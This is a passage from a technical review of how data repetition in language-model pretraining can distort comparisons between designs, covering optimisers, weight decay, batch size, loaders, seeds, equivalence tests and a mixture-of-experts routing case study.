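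The ranking can reverse without any abrupt change. From eight epochs on, AdamW's increase in loss from repetition is between 76% and 81% of Muon's. That difference of about a fifth amounts to roughly 0.01 when the increases are near 0.05, and roughly 0.15 when they are near 0.75. The fresh-text difference stays at 0.040 throughout, so the difference between the increases eventually exceeds it.

Chai and Xiong do not explain why repeating data hurts Muon more. One possibility is that an optimiser that learns faster from fresh text also fits the details of repeated text sooner. Checking this would require the training losses from both sets of runs.

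Each cell of the table is a single run. Two independent one-epoch runs at this model size differed by 0.0011, so chance cannot explain a shift of 0.147, but the difference of 0.003 at sixteen epochs could easily have had the other sign. The training settings are a bigger limitation. The runs used neither weight decay nor dropout, and either might move the point where the ranking reverses. Thirty-two passes over 100 million tokens is also extreme, and both models ended with losses more than 50% above their fresh-text baselines. The table is therefore strong evidence that repeating the same data can harm two models by different amounts, but weak evidence that AdamW is the better choice for repeated data in general.

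At four epochs, Muon leads by 0.033 and repetition worsens AdamW's result by 0.005, so the algebraic bound rules out repetition as the source of the lead. At eight epochs, the lead is 0.028 and repetition worsens AdamW's result by 0.036, so the bound no longer guarantees the ranking, although the ranking is still correct.

### Weight decay

Strong weight decay hurts models trained on fresh text but helps those trained on heavily repeated text. Lovelace and colleagues trained the same range of model sizes and corpora with weight decay at the usual 0.1 and at 1.0. The higher value gave a higher loss at every compute budget when the text was fresh, but it cut P, the coefficient of their repetition penalty, by about 70% when the text was repeated.

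In one test, Lovelace and colleagues trained two 374-million-parameter models, matched except for weight decay, for six passes over 250 million tokens. The model with strong weight decay reached a perplexity of 22.93 and the other 23.38, a difference of 0.019 nats. The formulas they fitted to their single-epoch runs imply the opposite ranking on 1.5 billion fresh tokens, with strong weight decay worse by about 0.07 nats. If so, repetition raises loss by about 0.09 nats more in the model without strong weight decay, nearly five times the gap between the two models after repeated training. This estimate relies on a fitted curve for the fresh-text losses and on one run per setting for the repeated data.

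The advantage of strong weight decay depends on how scarce the data are. With 250 million unique tokens, the penalty law predicts a crossover at about 3 × 10^18 training floating-point operations, close to the budget of that pair. With 500 million unique tokens, the predicted crossover is about 10^19, and near that budget the usual weight decay still gave slightly lower perplexity (18.52 against 18.75). The two models in that test differed somewhat in size and number of epochs because each used the law's recommended configuration for its weight decay.

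Lovelace and colleagues also tried weight decay of 0.5 and 3.0. P fell by a factor of 29 as weight decay rose from 0.1 to 3.0, but changed by only 5% when they switched to a more heavily filtered corpus. The cancellation argument relies on the models sharing a corpus, but the choice of corpus hardly affected the penalty in this case. The argument doesn't cover differences in weight decay, which had a much larger effect.

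Using the same weight decay for both designs can also put one at a disadvantage. Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens and found that the best value was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters, 1.6 for one with 300 million and 3.2 for the two largest. A shared value of 0.8 would suit the smallest model but leave the largest underregularised. A researcher can avoid this problem by tuning each design separately with equal effort, but the settings are then no longer fixed, and the result compares the designs at their best.

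### Batch size

The batch size is the amount of text the model processes before each update. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained models of three sizes on 1 billion unique tokens and varied the batch size from 16 or 32 to 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens. For each combination of model size and batch size, Min tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs, and recorded the lowest validation loss.

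A batch of 64 was best for all three model sizes. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it gave a loss of 2.977 nats, against 3.124 with a batch of 512. Two published formulas for single-pass training give batches 2.9 and 4.7 times larger than 64 for the computation used in that run. According to Min, small batches give noisier updates, which stop the model from fitting the repeated text too closely. The losses are consistent with this explanation, since late in training the model with a batch of 512 had a lower training loss than the one with 64 but a higher validation loss. With a batch of 16, however, the extra updates led to overfitting, so noisier updates alone are not enough to prevent it.

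Batch size also affects comparisons between other designs. With a batch of 512, the 1.5-billion-parameter model beat the 474-million-parameter one by only 0.012 nats (3.124 against 3.136). With a batch of 64, the gap was 0.116 (2.977 against 3.093). Both comparisons use the same billion tokens, yet the measured benefit of the larger model differs almost tenfold. The models stopped at different numbers of epochs because Min chose the best number for each, so these figures compare what each design can achieve with the corpus and do not isolate the penalty from repetition at a fixed R.

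Min also compared repeated runs with fresh-text runs at several batch sizes. With large batches, training on repeated text matched training on fresh text for more epochs, but for fewer updates. One epoch of a billion tokens is about 480 updates with a batch of 512 and about 3,800 with a batch of 64, so after the same number of epochs the small-batch model has had eight times as many updates in which to fit the text. A rule such as "four epochs do little harm" therefore depends on the batch size, even if none is stated.

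### Data loaders that differ only under repetition

Data loaders are the clearest case, because their fresh-text difference is zero by construction. A loader is the part of the training program that joins documents, cuts the result into fixed-length sequences and groups these into batches. Min compared three loaders. The first presents the same batches in the same order every epoch. The second keeps the same sequences but mixes them into new batches each epoch. The third shuffles the documents and cuts new sequences each epoch, so that a document appears beside different neighbours and at different positions.

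In a single pass the three are equivalent. Under repetition, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached these losses in nats, with the best number of epochs in brackets:

| Loader | Batch of 64 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequences and batches | 3.011 (16) | 3.205 (8) |
| Fixed sequences, new batches | 2.977 (20) | 3.124 (8) |
| New sequences and batches | 2.971 (24) | 3.064 (24) |

With a batch size of 512, the two loaders with fixed sequences both gave their lowest loss at eight epochs. Both models had processed the same number of tokens by then, so the whole 0.081 difference in loss between them comes from how much repetition harmed each one. The loader that cuts new sequences lowered the loss by another 0.060, partly because the model could train for three times as many epochs before its loss rose. With a batch size of 64, the total spread was 0.040 instead of 0.141, probably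 because the noise from small batches already reduces some of the harm from repetition.

Given these results, "the same order" in a paired comparison should mean that models A and B see the same sequence of batches. The order can differ between epochs, and repeating it exactly in each epoch is likely to raise both models' losses.

Min found a similar dependence for weight tying, in which a model uses one table of numbers both to read tokens and predict them. With a batch of 512, tying improved the loss by 0.003 nats when the table had no weight decay and by 0.020 when it had some. A study that tested only one of these conditions could find either a negligible effect or a clear one, even though all the models had seen the same text.

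### Re-tokenising and sparse training

Some methods aim to reduce the harm from repeating data, so the ranking of models will probably depend on the number of epochs. One example is the random splitting of words into tokens mentioned in the previous section. Chai and Xiong tested it on about 100 million tokens, with three pairs of runs for each number of epochs.

Compared with normal tokenising, the method raised loss by 0.021 bits per byte after one epoch and 0.010 after four, but lowered it by 0.022 after eight and 0.154 after sixteen. Because the corpus stayed the same size, the one-epoch result compares the methods on fresh text at only 100 million tokens, whereas the sixteen-epoch models processed 1.6 billion. The method makes ordinary text harder to predict, so it would be surprising if training on 1.6 billion tokens of fresh text produced a gain of anything like 0.154.

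Sparse training is a less obvious case, because its main purpose is to save computation. *When Data Is Scarce* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which a fixed share of the network's weights is zero at any time. During training, the program repeatedly removes the smallest remaining weights and lets others, chosen at random, grow in their place. Over the whole run, it therefore updates more weights than the network uses at any one moment.

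Wu and colleagues ran 500 experiments on C4, using models with 15 to 960 million non-zero weights and training for up to 16 epochs. They fitted the discount law described earlier and let its constant R*, which governs how quickly repeated tokens lose value, vary with sparsity. R* was 4.4 for dense models and about 6.9 for models with half their weights at zero. By that law, sixteen passes over a corpus are worth as much as fresh text 5.3 times the size of the corpus for the dense model and 7.1 times for the sparse one. At four passes the multiples are much closer, at 3.2 and 3.4.

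With the same number of non-zero weights, moderately sparse models did slightly better than dense ones after a single pass, and their performance also drops less when the text repeats. A comparison at sixteen epochs would therefore rank the models correctly but overstate the benefit of sparsity.

The constants are somewhat uncertain because the law they come from cannot represent a loss that rises with further epochs, and because Wu and colleagues set learning rates by a general rule instead of tuning them for each configuration. The direction of the effect is more certain, since the measured gap between repeated and fresh runs also shrank at moderate sparsity. The result does not apply directly to mixture-of-experts models like those of Ternovtsii and Bilak. Wu and colleagues distinguish mixture-of-experts sparsity from the kind they studied, because each expert still trains in the ordinary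 dense way.

### When the costs are likely to be close

The cancellation argument is safest when repetition raises both models' loss only slightly, because the difference between two non-negative increases cannot exceed the larger one. In the optimiser table, going from one epoch to two changed the difference between Muon and AdamW by 0.001, and going to four changed it by 0.006. Muennighoff and colleagues likewise found that training for up to four epochs made a negligible difference to loss at a fixed compute budget.

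However, four epochs are harmless only if the corpus is large enough for the model. For four epochs over 500 million tokens, Chai and Xiong's formula predicts a penalty of about 0.012 bits per byte with 100 million parameters and about 0.14 with a billion. The larger penalty could differ substantially between two designs.

Comparing models of similar size also helps. At eight epochs over 500 million tokens, the formula gives 0.029 for a model with 100 million parameters and 0.035 for one with 120 million. A new design that adds 20% more parameters is therefore at a disadvantage of about 0.006 from repetition alone. Many published improvements on small corpora are smaller than that, so a researcher who ignores this effect may discard a useful design.

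Regularisation is harder to judge from a description of the two models. Weight decay and dropout are easy to match, but a design can have a regularising effect that nobody intended. Anything that adds noise to training or varies which weights an update changes might reduce the harm from repeated data. Repetition is more likely to harm two versions of a model equally if they differ only in, say, the shape of an activation function than if one is dense and the other sparse.

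A researcher with no more text can still check whether further repetition harms both designs equally, for example by training both on half the corpus for twice as many epochs, which keeps the number of training tokens the same. If A's advantage hardly changes, the extra repetition has harmed both by about the same amount. If the advantage shrinks, A was harmed more, and if it grows, B was. In the optimiser runs, doubling the epochs from four to eight reduced Muon's advantage by 0.005, and doubling them again reduced it by 0.025, so the trend was visible well before the ranking reversed. This check cannot replace a run on fresh text, because repetition that harms both designs equally between eight and sixteen epochs may already have harmed one more than the other by eight.

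### What shared seeds remove

Even if the costs are equal, the observed difference between two designs includes some chance variation. Researchers usually reduce it by training both designs with the same seed, repeating this with several seeds and averaging the differences. If each design's loss varies between seeds with standard deviation σ, and the two losses in a pair have correlation ρ, then

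variance of the difference = 2σ² × (1 − ρ)

Suppose each model's loss has a standard deviation of σ = 0.002 bits per byte across seeds. The difference between two models' losses then has a standard deviation of 0.0028 if the losses are uncorrelated, and 0.0013 if their correlation is 0.8. Pairing runs by seed reduces the spread because a seed that gives an unfavourable text order or starting weights hurts both models, and this shared effect cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other.

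How much variation cancels in the difference between two models depends on what they share. Chai and Xiong give both models in a pair the same data order and starting weights, which is possible because they compare ways of presenting data to the same network. Two different architectures can share the data order, but if their layers have different shapes, the same seed gives them unrelated starting weights, and the variation from those weights stays in the difference.

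Pairing can even fail to help. Min repeated some runs on three independently drawn samples of 1 billion tokens. After 20 epochs, the loss was 0.0234, 0.0234 and 0.0250 nats higher with a batch size of 32 than with 64. The standard deviation of these differences is 0.0009, slightly more than expected if the paired losses were unrelated. With three samples this may be chance, but it is a reason for researchers to report the spread of the differences instead of assuming that pairing made it small.

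More seeds reduce only chance variation. They narrow the interval around L_B − L_A, but that quantity still includes the difference in how much repetition raises each model's loss. A hundred pairs of runs at 32 epochs would have measured AdamW's advantage over Muon at 32 epochs very precisely, without bringing the estimate any closer to the difference on fresh text.

### Why resampling the validation text is not enough

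Many researchers train each design only once, because training takes much more compute than evaluation. To get an interval for the difference in loss between two models, they divide the validation text into batches, calculate the difference on each batch, resample the batches with replacement many times, and see how much the average difference varies. This procedure, called bootstrapping, is a valid way to estimate how much the difference between these two trained models depends on which validation texts the researcher happened to use.

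A confidence interval computed over validation tokens does not show how much the difference in loss between two models would change if they were trained again. Suppose the per-token difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats and tokens are independent. The standard error of the mean difference is then 0.0005 nats with 1 million validation tokens and 0.00005 nats with 100 million. More tokens can make the interval arbitrarily narrow, but training with a new seed might still change the mean difference by 0.005 nats.

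Chai and Xiong's runs show that this hidden variation can be large relative to a small effect. They measured the penalty from a second epoch for a 78-million-parameter model with three seeds, and the results ranged from 0.0003 to 0.003 bits per byte. With only one of those seeds, a researcher could have reported a negligible penalty or one ten times larger, and the bootstrap interval would have been narrow in either case. They set their threshold at 0.002 because of this spread.

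### How few seeds widen the interval

With n paired differences, the usual 95% interval is

mean ± t × s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. The multiplier t allows for the fact that s is itself an estimate from only a few numbers. With many pairs it is close to 1.96. With six pairs it is 2.57, with three it is 4.30, and with two it is 12.7. The interval therefore extends 1.05 s on either side of the mean with six pairs, 2.48 s with three and about 9 s with two. Doubling the number of pairs from three to six more than halves the interval, a much better return than the same number of additional runs would give later on.

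Correcting for multiple comparisons widens the intervals further, because each comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. Chai and Xiong made 20 comparisons, using three pairs, to test whether the best number of epochs was better than its neighbours. The correction raised the interval multiplier from 4.30 to 19.96, and they could not show for any model that both neighbouring epoch counts were worse than the best one.

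Their study of concentrated repetition used carefully paired training sets to test whether it matters how a fixed number of repeats is spread over the corpus. In the spread version, half of the training tokens came from a subset that the model saw twice. In the concentrated version, a third of the tokens came from a subset that the model saw four times and that was a third as large as the subset in the spread version. In both versions, the model saw the rest of the text only once. Both had about 805 million training tokens, the same amount of unique text and the same total number of repeats.

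Chai and Xiong trained 45-million-parameter models on three text sources, with six pairs per source. Averaged over the sources, concentrating the repeats raised the loss by 0.0039 bits per byte (interval 0.0033 to 0.0045). The effect is only about twice the smallest difference they would trust between single runs, but the whole interval is well above zero. With three pairs per source and the same spread, the interval would have been about 0.0025 to 0.0053.

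They also used a sign-flip test, which does not assume that the differences follow a bell curve. If concentration made no difference, each pair would be equally likely to favour either version, so all 2^6 = 64 patterns of plus and minus signs across the six pairs would be equally likely. All six averages were positive, and only the all-negative pattern is equally extreme, so the p-value is 2/64, or 0.031, the smallest possible with six pairs. With three pairs the smallest possible p-value is 2/8, or 0.25, so the test could not reach the usual threshold of 0.05, however large the effect.

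### Different, equivalent or unresolved

The cancellation argument is that two quantities are equal, and failing to find a difference between them is poor evidence for that. A study with two noisy pairs will miss almost any difference. In an equivalence test, the researcher instead assumes that the quantities differ by enough to matter unless the data rule this out. Before looking at the results, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The data support equivalence only if the whole interval for the difference lies within that margin on both sides of zero.

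Chai and Xiong set a margin of 0.005 bits per byte for comparing two model sizes, 45 million and 185 million parameters. For each size, they measured the increase in bits per byte from drawing half the training text from a repeated subset, then subtracted the smaller model's increase from the larger model's. This difference is the term C_B − C_A from the algebra, although each model had a corpus proportional to its size and the two did not share their data. The table applies the same margin to the concentration result, although Chai and Xiong had not set one for it.

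| Comparison | Pairs | Mean | 95% interval | Excludes zero | Within ±0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated minus spread repeats | 6 | 0.0039 | 0.0033 to 0.0045 | Yes | Yes |
| Larger minus smaller model's cost, subset seen 8 times | 3 | −0.0138 | −0.0192 to −0.0083 | Yes | No |
| Larger minus smaller model's cost, subset seen twice | 3 | −0.0030 | −0.0093 to 0.0032 | No | No |

The effect of concentration differs from zero but, by this margin, is too small to matter. The models' costs clearly differed when they saw the subset eight times. The result for two passes is unresolved, because the costs may be equal or the larger model's may be lower by as much as 0.009. A non-significant difference across three pairs does not justify treating the costs as equal. Six pairs with the same mean and spread would have given an interval from about −0.0056 to −0.0004, which excludes zero.

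The margin within which two designs count as equally affected by repetition must be small relative to the lead being claimed. If design A leads by 0.03, it is enough to show that the effect of repetition differs by less than 0.005 between the designs. If A leads by 0.004, that margin is too wide, because a difference within it could account for the whole lead. Testing this directly also requires training both designs on fresh text to measure how much repetition affects each.

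A finding that two designs perform equally well after repeated training is no more reliable than a finding that one is better. In the optimiser table, Muon and AdamW are only 0.003 apart at sixteen epochs, which is inside the margin of 0.005. A comparison with enough seeds might have found them equivalent on that corpus, yet they are 0.040 apart on fresh text.

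## Repeating the comparison on fresh text or another corpus

A researcher who suspects that repetition has distorted a comparison can train both designs again on different text. One option is to train each model for a single pass over fresh text, so that no text is deliberately repeated. The other is to train for many passes again, but on a corpus from a different source.

If design A beats design B on Wikipedia articles and again on web pages, A's lead is unlikely to depend on some peculiarity of Wikipedia, but it could still depend on repetition. If repetition harms B more than A, it will probably do so on both corpora and inflate both leads. In the optimiser runs in the previous section, AdamW overtook Muon after 32 epochs. Thirty-two epochs over a second corpus might well have put AdamW ahead again, and the matching results would have wrongly made AdamW look like the better optimiser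 for fresh text.

### Four runs instead of two

The full test is to train both designs on repeated text and on fresh text. Chai and Xiong's optimiser runs include this two-by-two comparison. Each of the four runs below processed 3.2 billion tokens, and the losses are in bits per byte.

| | Muon | AdamW | AdamW minus Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh: 1 epoch over 3.2 billion tokens | 1.1129 | 1.1527 | 0.0398 |
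| Repeated: 4 epochs over 0.8 billion tokens | 1.1244 | 1.1577 | 0.0333 |
| Repeated minus fresh | 0.0115 | 0.0050 | −0.0065 |

The number in the bottom right corner is the difference between two differences. In the notation of the previous section, with Muon as A and AdamW as B,

(L_B − L_A) − (F_B − F_A) = C_B − C_A

The cancellation argument requires this quantity to be zero. Here it is −0.0065, so repetition harmed Muon slightly more and removed about a sixth of its lead.

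The fresh row alone shows which design is better on fresh text, so a researcher who only wants to defend a ranking needs just one new run per design. The bottom corner shows how much repetition changed the lead, which matters if the paper also reports the size of an improvement. If the ranking reverses on fresh text, the original result may still be useful to people who have to repeat their data.

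The number in the bottom corner is also the hardest to measure precisely, because it combines four losses. If those losses vary independently and equally between seeds, its variance is twice that of the difference in loss between two runs, so it takes twice as many seeds to reach the same precision.

### What the runs have to share

In each design, the repeated-text and fresh-text runs need the same model, batch size, learning-rate schedule, number of training tokens and validation set. If the repeated-text run makes ten passes over 100 million tokens, the fresh-text run makes one pass over 1 billion new tokens.

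A fresh rerun needs no more computation than the original. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, whether the tokens are new or repeated. For a model with 100 million parameters, ten passes over 100 million tokens and one pass over a billion both take about 6 × 10^17. The fresh run needs ten times as much text, but for a small model that is usually easy to find. A billion tokens is a tenth of the public FineWeb sample on which Lovelace and colleagues trained their models.

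The new text should come from the same source as the old, or the comparison will mix the effect of repetition with the effect of a different kind of text. Chai and Xiong needed more than their 25.8 billion tokens of CommonCrawl text for nine of their runs, so they extended the collection, keeping the original text as its first part and leaving the test set unchanged. Curated corpora are harder to extend. WikiText-103 consists of articles that Wikipedia lists as good or featured (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026, *Repetition Mismatch*), so making it ten times as large would require adding ordinary articles.

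A researcher without more text of the same kind can instead compare one pass over the whole corpus with four passes over a quarter of it. Both runs process the same number of tokens. By Chai and Xiong's formula for the harm from repetition, four passes over a quarter of a corpus do as much harm as thirteen passes over all of it, because three extra epochs divided by a quarter of the text equals twelve extra epochs divided by the full text. This smaller experiment can therefore imitate quite heavy repetition. However, its models train for only a thirteenth as long as in a thirteen-epoch study, so it may miss differences between designs that appear late in training.

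Even a shared validation set can bias the comparison if it contains near-copies of the repeated corpus. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) trained 50-million-parameter models on a mixture of Wikipedia-derived and general web text. They scored the models on clean held-out articles and on held-out text that overlapped heavily with the Wikipedia part of the training data. The loss on the overlapping text was lower than on the clean articles by 0.13 nats after one pass over the Wikipedia part and by 0.58 nats after 48 passes. The difference was only 0.07 nats for models trained on as many tokens as in the 48-pass runs but no Wikipedia-derived text. Near-copies would therefore lower the losses in the repeated row of a two-by-two table much more than those in the fresh row.

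### The same number of epochs on another corpus

Lovelace and colleagues repeated their comparison of scaling laws on FineWeb-Edu. They refitted their five formulas, two that discount repeated tokens and three that add a penalty, and the formulas ranked in the same order as on FineWeb. On runs with repeated data, the two discount formulas explained 63% of the variation in loss, the simplest penalty formula 95% and the most flexible one 99%.

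This was a fairly easy test, because FineWeb-Edu is a filtered part of FineWeb and the models, tokenizer and training settings stayed the same. The runs that Muennighoff and colleagues published in 2023 were a harder test, because they used a different corpus, model architecture and tokenizer. The penalty formulas still fitted better, but by less. They accounted for 94% to 96% of the variation among repeated runs, compared with 84% to 87% for the discount formulas.

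Some comparisons between training methods also give similar results on different kinds of text. In Chai and Xiong's experiment on concentrated repeats, described in the previous section, concentration raised the loss by 0.0049 bits per byte on web text and by 0.0034 on both code and books, and the loss rose in all 18 pairs of runs. A second pass over 1 billion tokens also gave 98% to 101% of the improvement that another billion fresh tokens would have given, across web text, scientific papers, books, code and Wikipedia.

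Results about heavy repetition carry over less well to other corpora. In the runs with 2.5 unique tokens per parameter described earlier, training for twelve epochs was better than training for one on CommonCrawl, by 0.014 to 0.043 bits per byte, but much worse on code. A researcher who tested only one corpus would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

Chai and Xiong relate such differences to the entropy of the text, which they calculate from how often each token occurs:

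H = −Σ p(t) × log₂ p(t)

Here p(t) is the share of tokens in the text that are t. A text with only two equally common tokens has an H of 1 bit, and a text with 1,024 equally common tokens has an H of 10 bits. In the experiment described earlier, heavy repetition did more harm on low-entropy text, and code had the lowest entropy of the seven sources. Ranking the sources by how far gzip could compress them gave the same order.

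To check whether the pattern was a coincidence, Chai and Xiong assigned the seven entropy values to the sources in all 5,040 possible ways. Fewer than 1% of the assignments correlated with the rise in loss as strongly as the real one did. This makes a coincidence unlikely but doesn't show that entropy is the cause, because code differs from books in many other ways. One possible explanation is that highly redundant text already repeats itself within a single pass, so the model has less left to learn from it on the next.

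Results on two collections of English prose may agree simply because the collections are alike. Code, or another source with a clearly different entropy, is a more demanding test. The amount of repetition matters too. Chai and Xiong trained 45-million-parameter models on half fresh text and half text from a subset that the models saw eight times, and the harm was almost the same on web text (0.032 bits per byte) as on code (0.034).

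### Larger models

Researchers often compare options on small models to choose one for a large model. Wang and Kanamori tested how well this works for choosing the number of epochs. They mixed a target corpus of 100 million tokens with general web text, keeping the target corpus at 80% of the training tokens, and varied the number of passes over the target corpus. Every run had its own complete learning-rate schedule. On two corpora, the better of two epoch counts for a small model was the worse one for a larger model. The table gives the differences in validation loss in nats.

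| Target corpus | Passes compared | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia-derived text | 24 and 36 | 35 million parameters: 36 better by 0.064 | 80 million: 24 better by 0.139 |
| Proof-Pile-2 (mathematics and code) | 8 and 16 | 50 million parameters: 16 better by 0.007 | 80 million: 8 better by 0.104 |

Wang and Kanamori then repeated the second comparison with 520-million-parameter models. Eight passes gave a lower loss than sixteen in all twelve pairs of runs, by an average of 0.524 nats in one set of six seeds and 0.509 in another. On two other corpora, the number of passes that was best for 80 million parameters gave a loss above the best measured value at 520 million, by 0.85 nats on biomedical papers and 2.49 nats on court decisions.

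Training the small model with more seeds would not have prevented these mistakes. It would have given a more precise estimate of the 0.007 advantage of sixteen passes, but the ranking at the larger size also depends on how much each of the two losses changes as the model grows, which can be estimated only from runs at several sizes. Before training any larger model, Wang and Kanamori used the loss curves at 35, 50 and 80 million parameters to choose three promising epoch counts for each of the last two corpora. At both 200 million and 520 million parameters, the three included the best of the seven counts they had originally planned to test.

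The target corpus stayed at 100 million tokens, so target tokens per parameter fell from about 2.9 in the smallest model to 0.2 in the largest. The best number of epochs falls with model size when the corpus is fixed, but hardly changes on web text when the corpus grows with the model (see the section on validation loss). Chai and Xiong also trained models on 20 tokens per parameter, with half the tokens from a subset seen eight times. The harm on web text then fell slightly with size, from 0.032 bits per byte at 45 million parameters to 0.022 at 1.2 billion. A ranking obtained under repetition is therefore more likely to hold for a larger model if the corpus grows with it.

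Wang and Kanamori's runs also differ in more than repetition, because each further pass over the target corpus added 25 million tokens of general text and lengthened the training schedule. Their results show that the best complete recipe changes with size, but they do not isolate the harm from repetition. The runs also compare epoch counts rather than model designs, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a better architecture stays better.

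Zhou and colleagues studied the amount of training instead of the size of the model. They mixed WikiText-103 (117 million tokens) with FineWeb and looked for the mixture that gave the lowest loss on held-out WikiText. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters and 3.74 billion training tokens, the best mixture contained 15% WikiText, or about five passes over it. In a trial run with a sixteenth of the training tokens, the best mixture was 100% WikiText, because that meant only two passes, whereas in the full run it would have meant 32.

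To correct this, Zhou and colleagues shrank the WikiText corpus along with the training run. With a sixteenth of the articles and a sixteenth of the training tokens, each mixture repeats WikiText as often as it would in the full run. The trial's estimate of the best share of FineWeb was then off by 0.10 instead of 0.85. For the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, the error instead rose from 0.25 to 0.55. That model did best with about 24 passes over WikiText in the full run, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that a sixteenth of the corpus contained too little text for it to learn from. They ran most configurations with only one seed, but the errors for the larger models are far bigger than the 0.05 steps in which they varied the mixture.

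### Repeats inside a single epoch

The fresh row of a two-by-two design assumes that a single epoch contains no repeats. Large web collections rarely meet this condition, even after deduplication. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) lists the kinds of repeats that tend to remain: near-copies of documents, pages built from the same template and paraphrases of the same content.

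*Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) argues that no filter can identify duplicates for all models, because what counts as a duplicate depends partly on the model. A weak model may learn different things from two articles about the same event, while a more capable model learns almost the same thing from both. Larger corpora also contain more such pairs. A corpus that is effectively free of duplicates for a small model may therefore still contain them for a large one.

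Chudnovsky and colleagues measured how much repeated documents can harm a model when most of its training text is new. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu. In every run with repeats, 90% of the training tokens came from documents that occurred once, and the other 10% came from a small pool of documents that each occurred R times. They used a smaller pool when R was larger, so the total amount of repeated text stayed the same.

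Loss was highest at intermediate values of R. The 34-million-parameter model did worst with a pool of about 50,000 tokens repeated 1,400 times, and the 344-million-parameter model with about 4.5 million tokens repeated 155 times. Across all combinations of model size and training length, the worst R raised loss by 1.0% to 4.2% compared with no repeats. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) had found the same kind of peak. That study trained all its models on the same number of tokens and expressed the harm as a loss of effective parameters, whereas Chudnovsky and colleagues scaled the training tokens with the model and expressed the harm as wasted computation.

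To do this, they fitted a curve of loss against computation to six runs without repeats, then used it to estimate how much computation would have given the same loss as a run with repeats. For the 344-million-parameter model at the worst R, this was 67% of the computation the run had used. A few per cent of extra loss can mean that a third of the computation was wasted, because loss falls slowly as computation grows. The exact percentage is uncertain because the curve has three constants and was fitted to six points.

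Chudnovsky and colleagues explain the peak with a linear regression in which the model's inputs include only some of the variables that determine the answer. The missing variables act as noise. Across r independent examples this noise partly averages out, so the variance of its sum grows in proportion to r, whereas r copies of one example repeat the same noise and the variance grows with r². A few copies have too little influence to matter. When only a handful of examples are heavily repeated, the model can fit them without much effect on its other predictions. The harm is greatest in between, when the repeated examples have a strong influence but are too numerous for the model to fit in this way.

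These experiments show how harmful hidden repetition can be, but they don't measure its effect in ordinary corpora. Chudnovsky and colleagues chose the 10% share partly because it was large enough to produce measurable harm, and deduplication should catch 155 identical copies of a document. Light duplication seems to do little damage. When Chai and Xiong drew half the training text from a subset that the models were trained on twice, the loss rose by no more than about 0.004 bits per byte at any model size from 45 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

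A fresh-text run is therefore still a good baseline if most of its duplicates are pairs. Any remaining duplicates raise its loss slightly, so the measured harm from deliberate repetition is a little too small. Training for several epochs also multiplies the duplicates already in a corpus, so a notice that occurs 30 times in the text appears 300 times over ten epochs. Someone preparing both corpora for a two-by-two design should clean them with the same filter and count how often the most common passages occur, because the total share of duplicated text does not show whether a few passages occur hundreds of times.

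## The tests applied to one study

Ternovtsii and Bilak defended their study of routing with all three arguments and a second corpus, and they published enough figures for a reader to check each one.

### The claim and the experiment

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of the many experts. Designers have put a lot of work into the path a token takes, for example by sending it through several groups of experts in turn. Ternovtsii and Bilak claim that this path hardly affects the model's final loss.

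Ternovtsii and Bilak trained five variants with three seeds each. Their main models have 76 to 84 million parameters, including embeddings, and eight layers with 1,024 experts each. Each expert has only 2,048 parameters. The router maps each token's internal representation to a direction in a 64-dimensional space and selects the experts whose learned directions are most similar. Every run took 50,000 steps of 32,768 tokens, for a total of 1.64 billion tokens, or about 14 passes over the 117 million tokens of WikiText-103.

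| Variant | How a token reaches its experts | Validation perplexity by seed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | Twelve experts at once | 33.93, 34.35, 34.37 | 34.22 |
| Deep | Four experts in each of three rounds | 34.62, 34.67, 34.67 | 34.65 |
| Magnitude | Wide, with a learned scale on the experts' output | 34.11, 34.17, 34.02 | 34.10 |
| Asymmetric | Deep, with one to four rounds depending on the layer | 34.59, 34.49, 34.72 | 34.60 |
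| Decoupled | Deep, with separate routing parameters for each round | 34.05, 33.95, 34.14 | 34.05 |

Cruder schemes did somewhat worse. In single-seed runs, a router with frozen random directions reached 35.03 and a fixed rule with no learning reached 36.04. A standard router with 5.3 times as many routing parameters reached 32.76, so the claim applies to the path through the experts, not to the size of the router.

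The claim is also limited to loss. On two of three multiple-choice tests, Wide scored worst of the three variants tested, although it had the lowest perplexity. All the models were close to chance on these tests, so the scores are weak evidence for or against Wide.

### Equivalence across batches and across seeds

Ternovtsii and Bilak chose an equivalence margin of 0.03 nats, or about one point of perplexity. They compared the variants on 50 batches of validation text, resampled the batches 10,000 times, and found all ten pairs equivalent. The largest difference was 0.023 nats, between Wide and Deep. Its 90% interval, the one used for an equivalence test at the 5% level, ran from 0.017 to 0.030, just touching the margin. With a margin of 0.02, only five pairs passed.

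Resampling batches leaves out the variation between training runs, which is considerable here. Two Wide models that differ only in their seed are 0.013 nats apart, with a 95% interval of 0.005 to 0.021. The interval excludes zero, so the difference counts as significant by this method, and it is more than half as large as the difference between Wide and Deep.

The table above allows a better test, with training runs as the unit instead of batches. With losses converted to nats and paired by seed, Deep's loss exceeds Wide's by 0.020, 0.009 and 0.009, a mean of 0.013 with a 90% interval from 0.002 to 0.024. The 0.023 in the batch analysis was high partly because the first Wide run had an unusually low loss. The same calculation for the other nine pairs also gives intervals within ±0.025. The claim of equivalence at 0.03 therefore holds under this stricter test for models trained on this repeated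 corpus.

Ternovtsii and Bilak's choice of 0.03 as the margin is more debatable. It is almost as large as the 0.033 nats by which the standard router beat the best Wide run, a difference they treat as a real advantage.

### The falling validation loss

Between steps 40,000 and 50,000, a span of 2.8 passes over the corpus, validation loss fell by 0.013 nats for Wide, 0.012 for Deep and 0.013 for a dense model, in which every token uses the whole network. All three models were still getting better at predicting new text, which is good evidence against overfitting in the strict sense.

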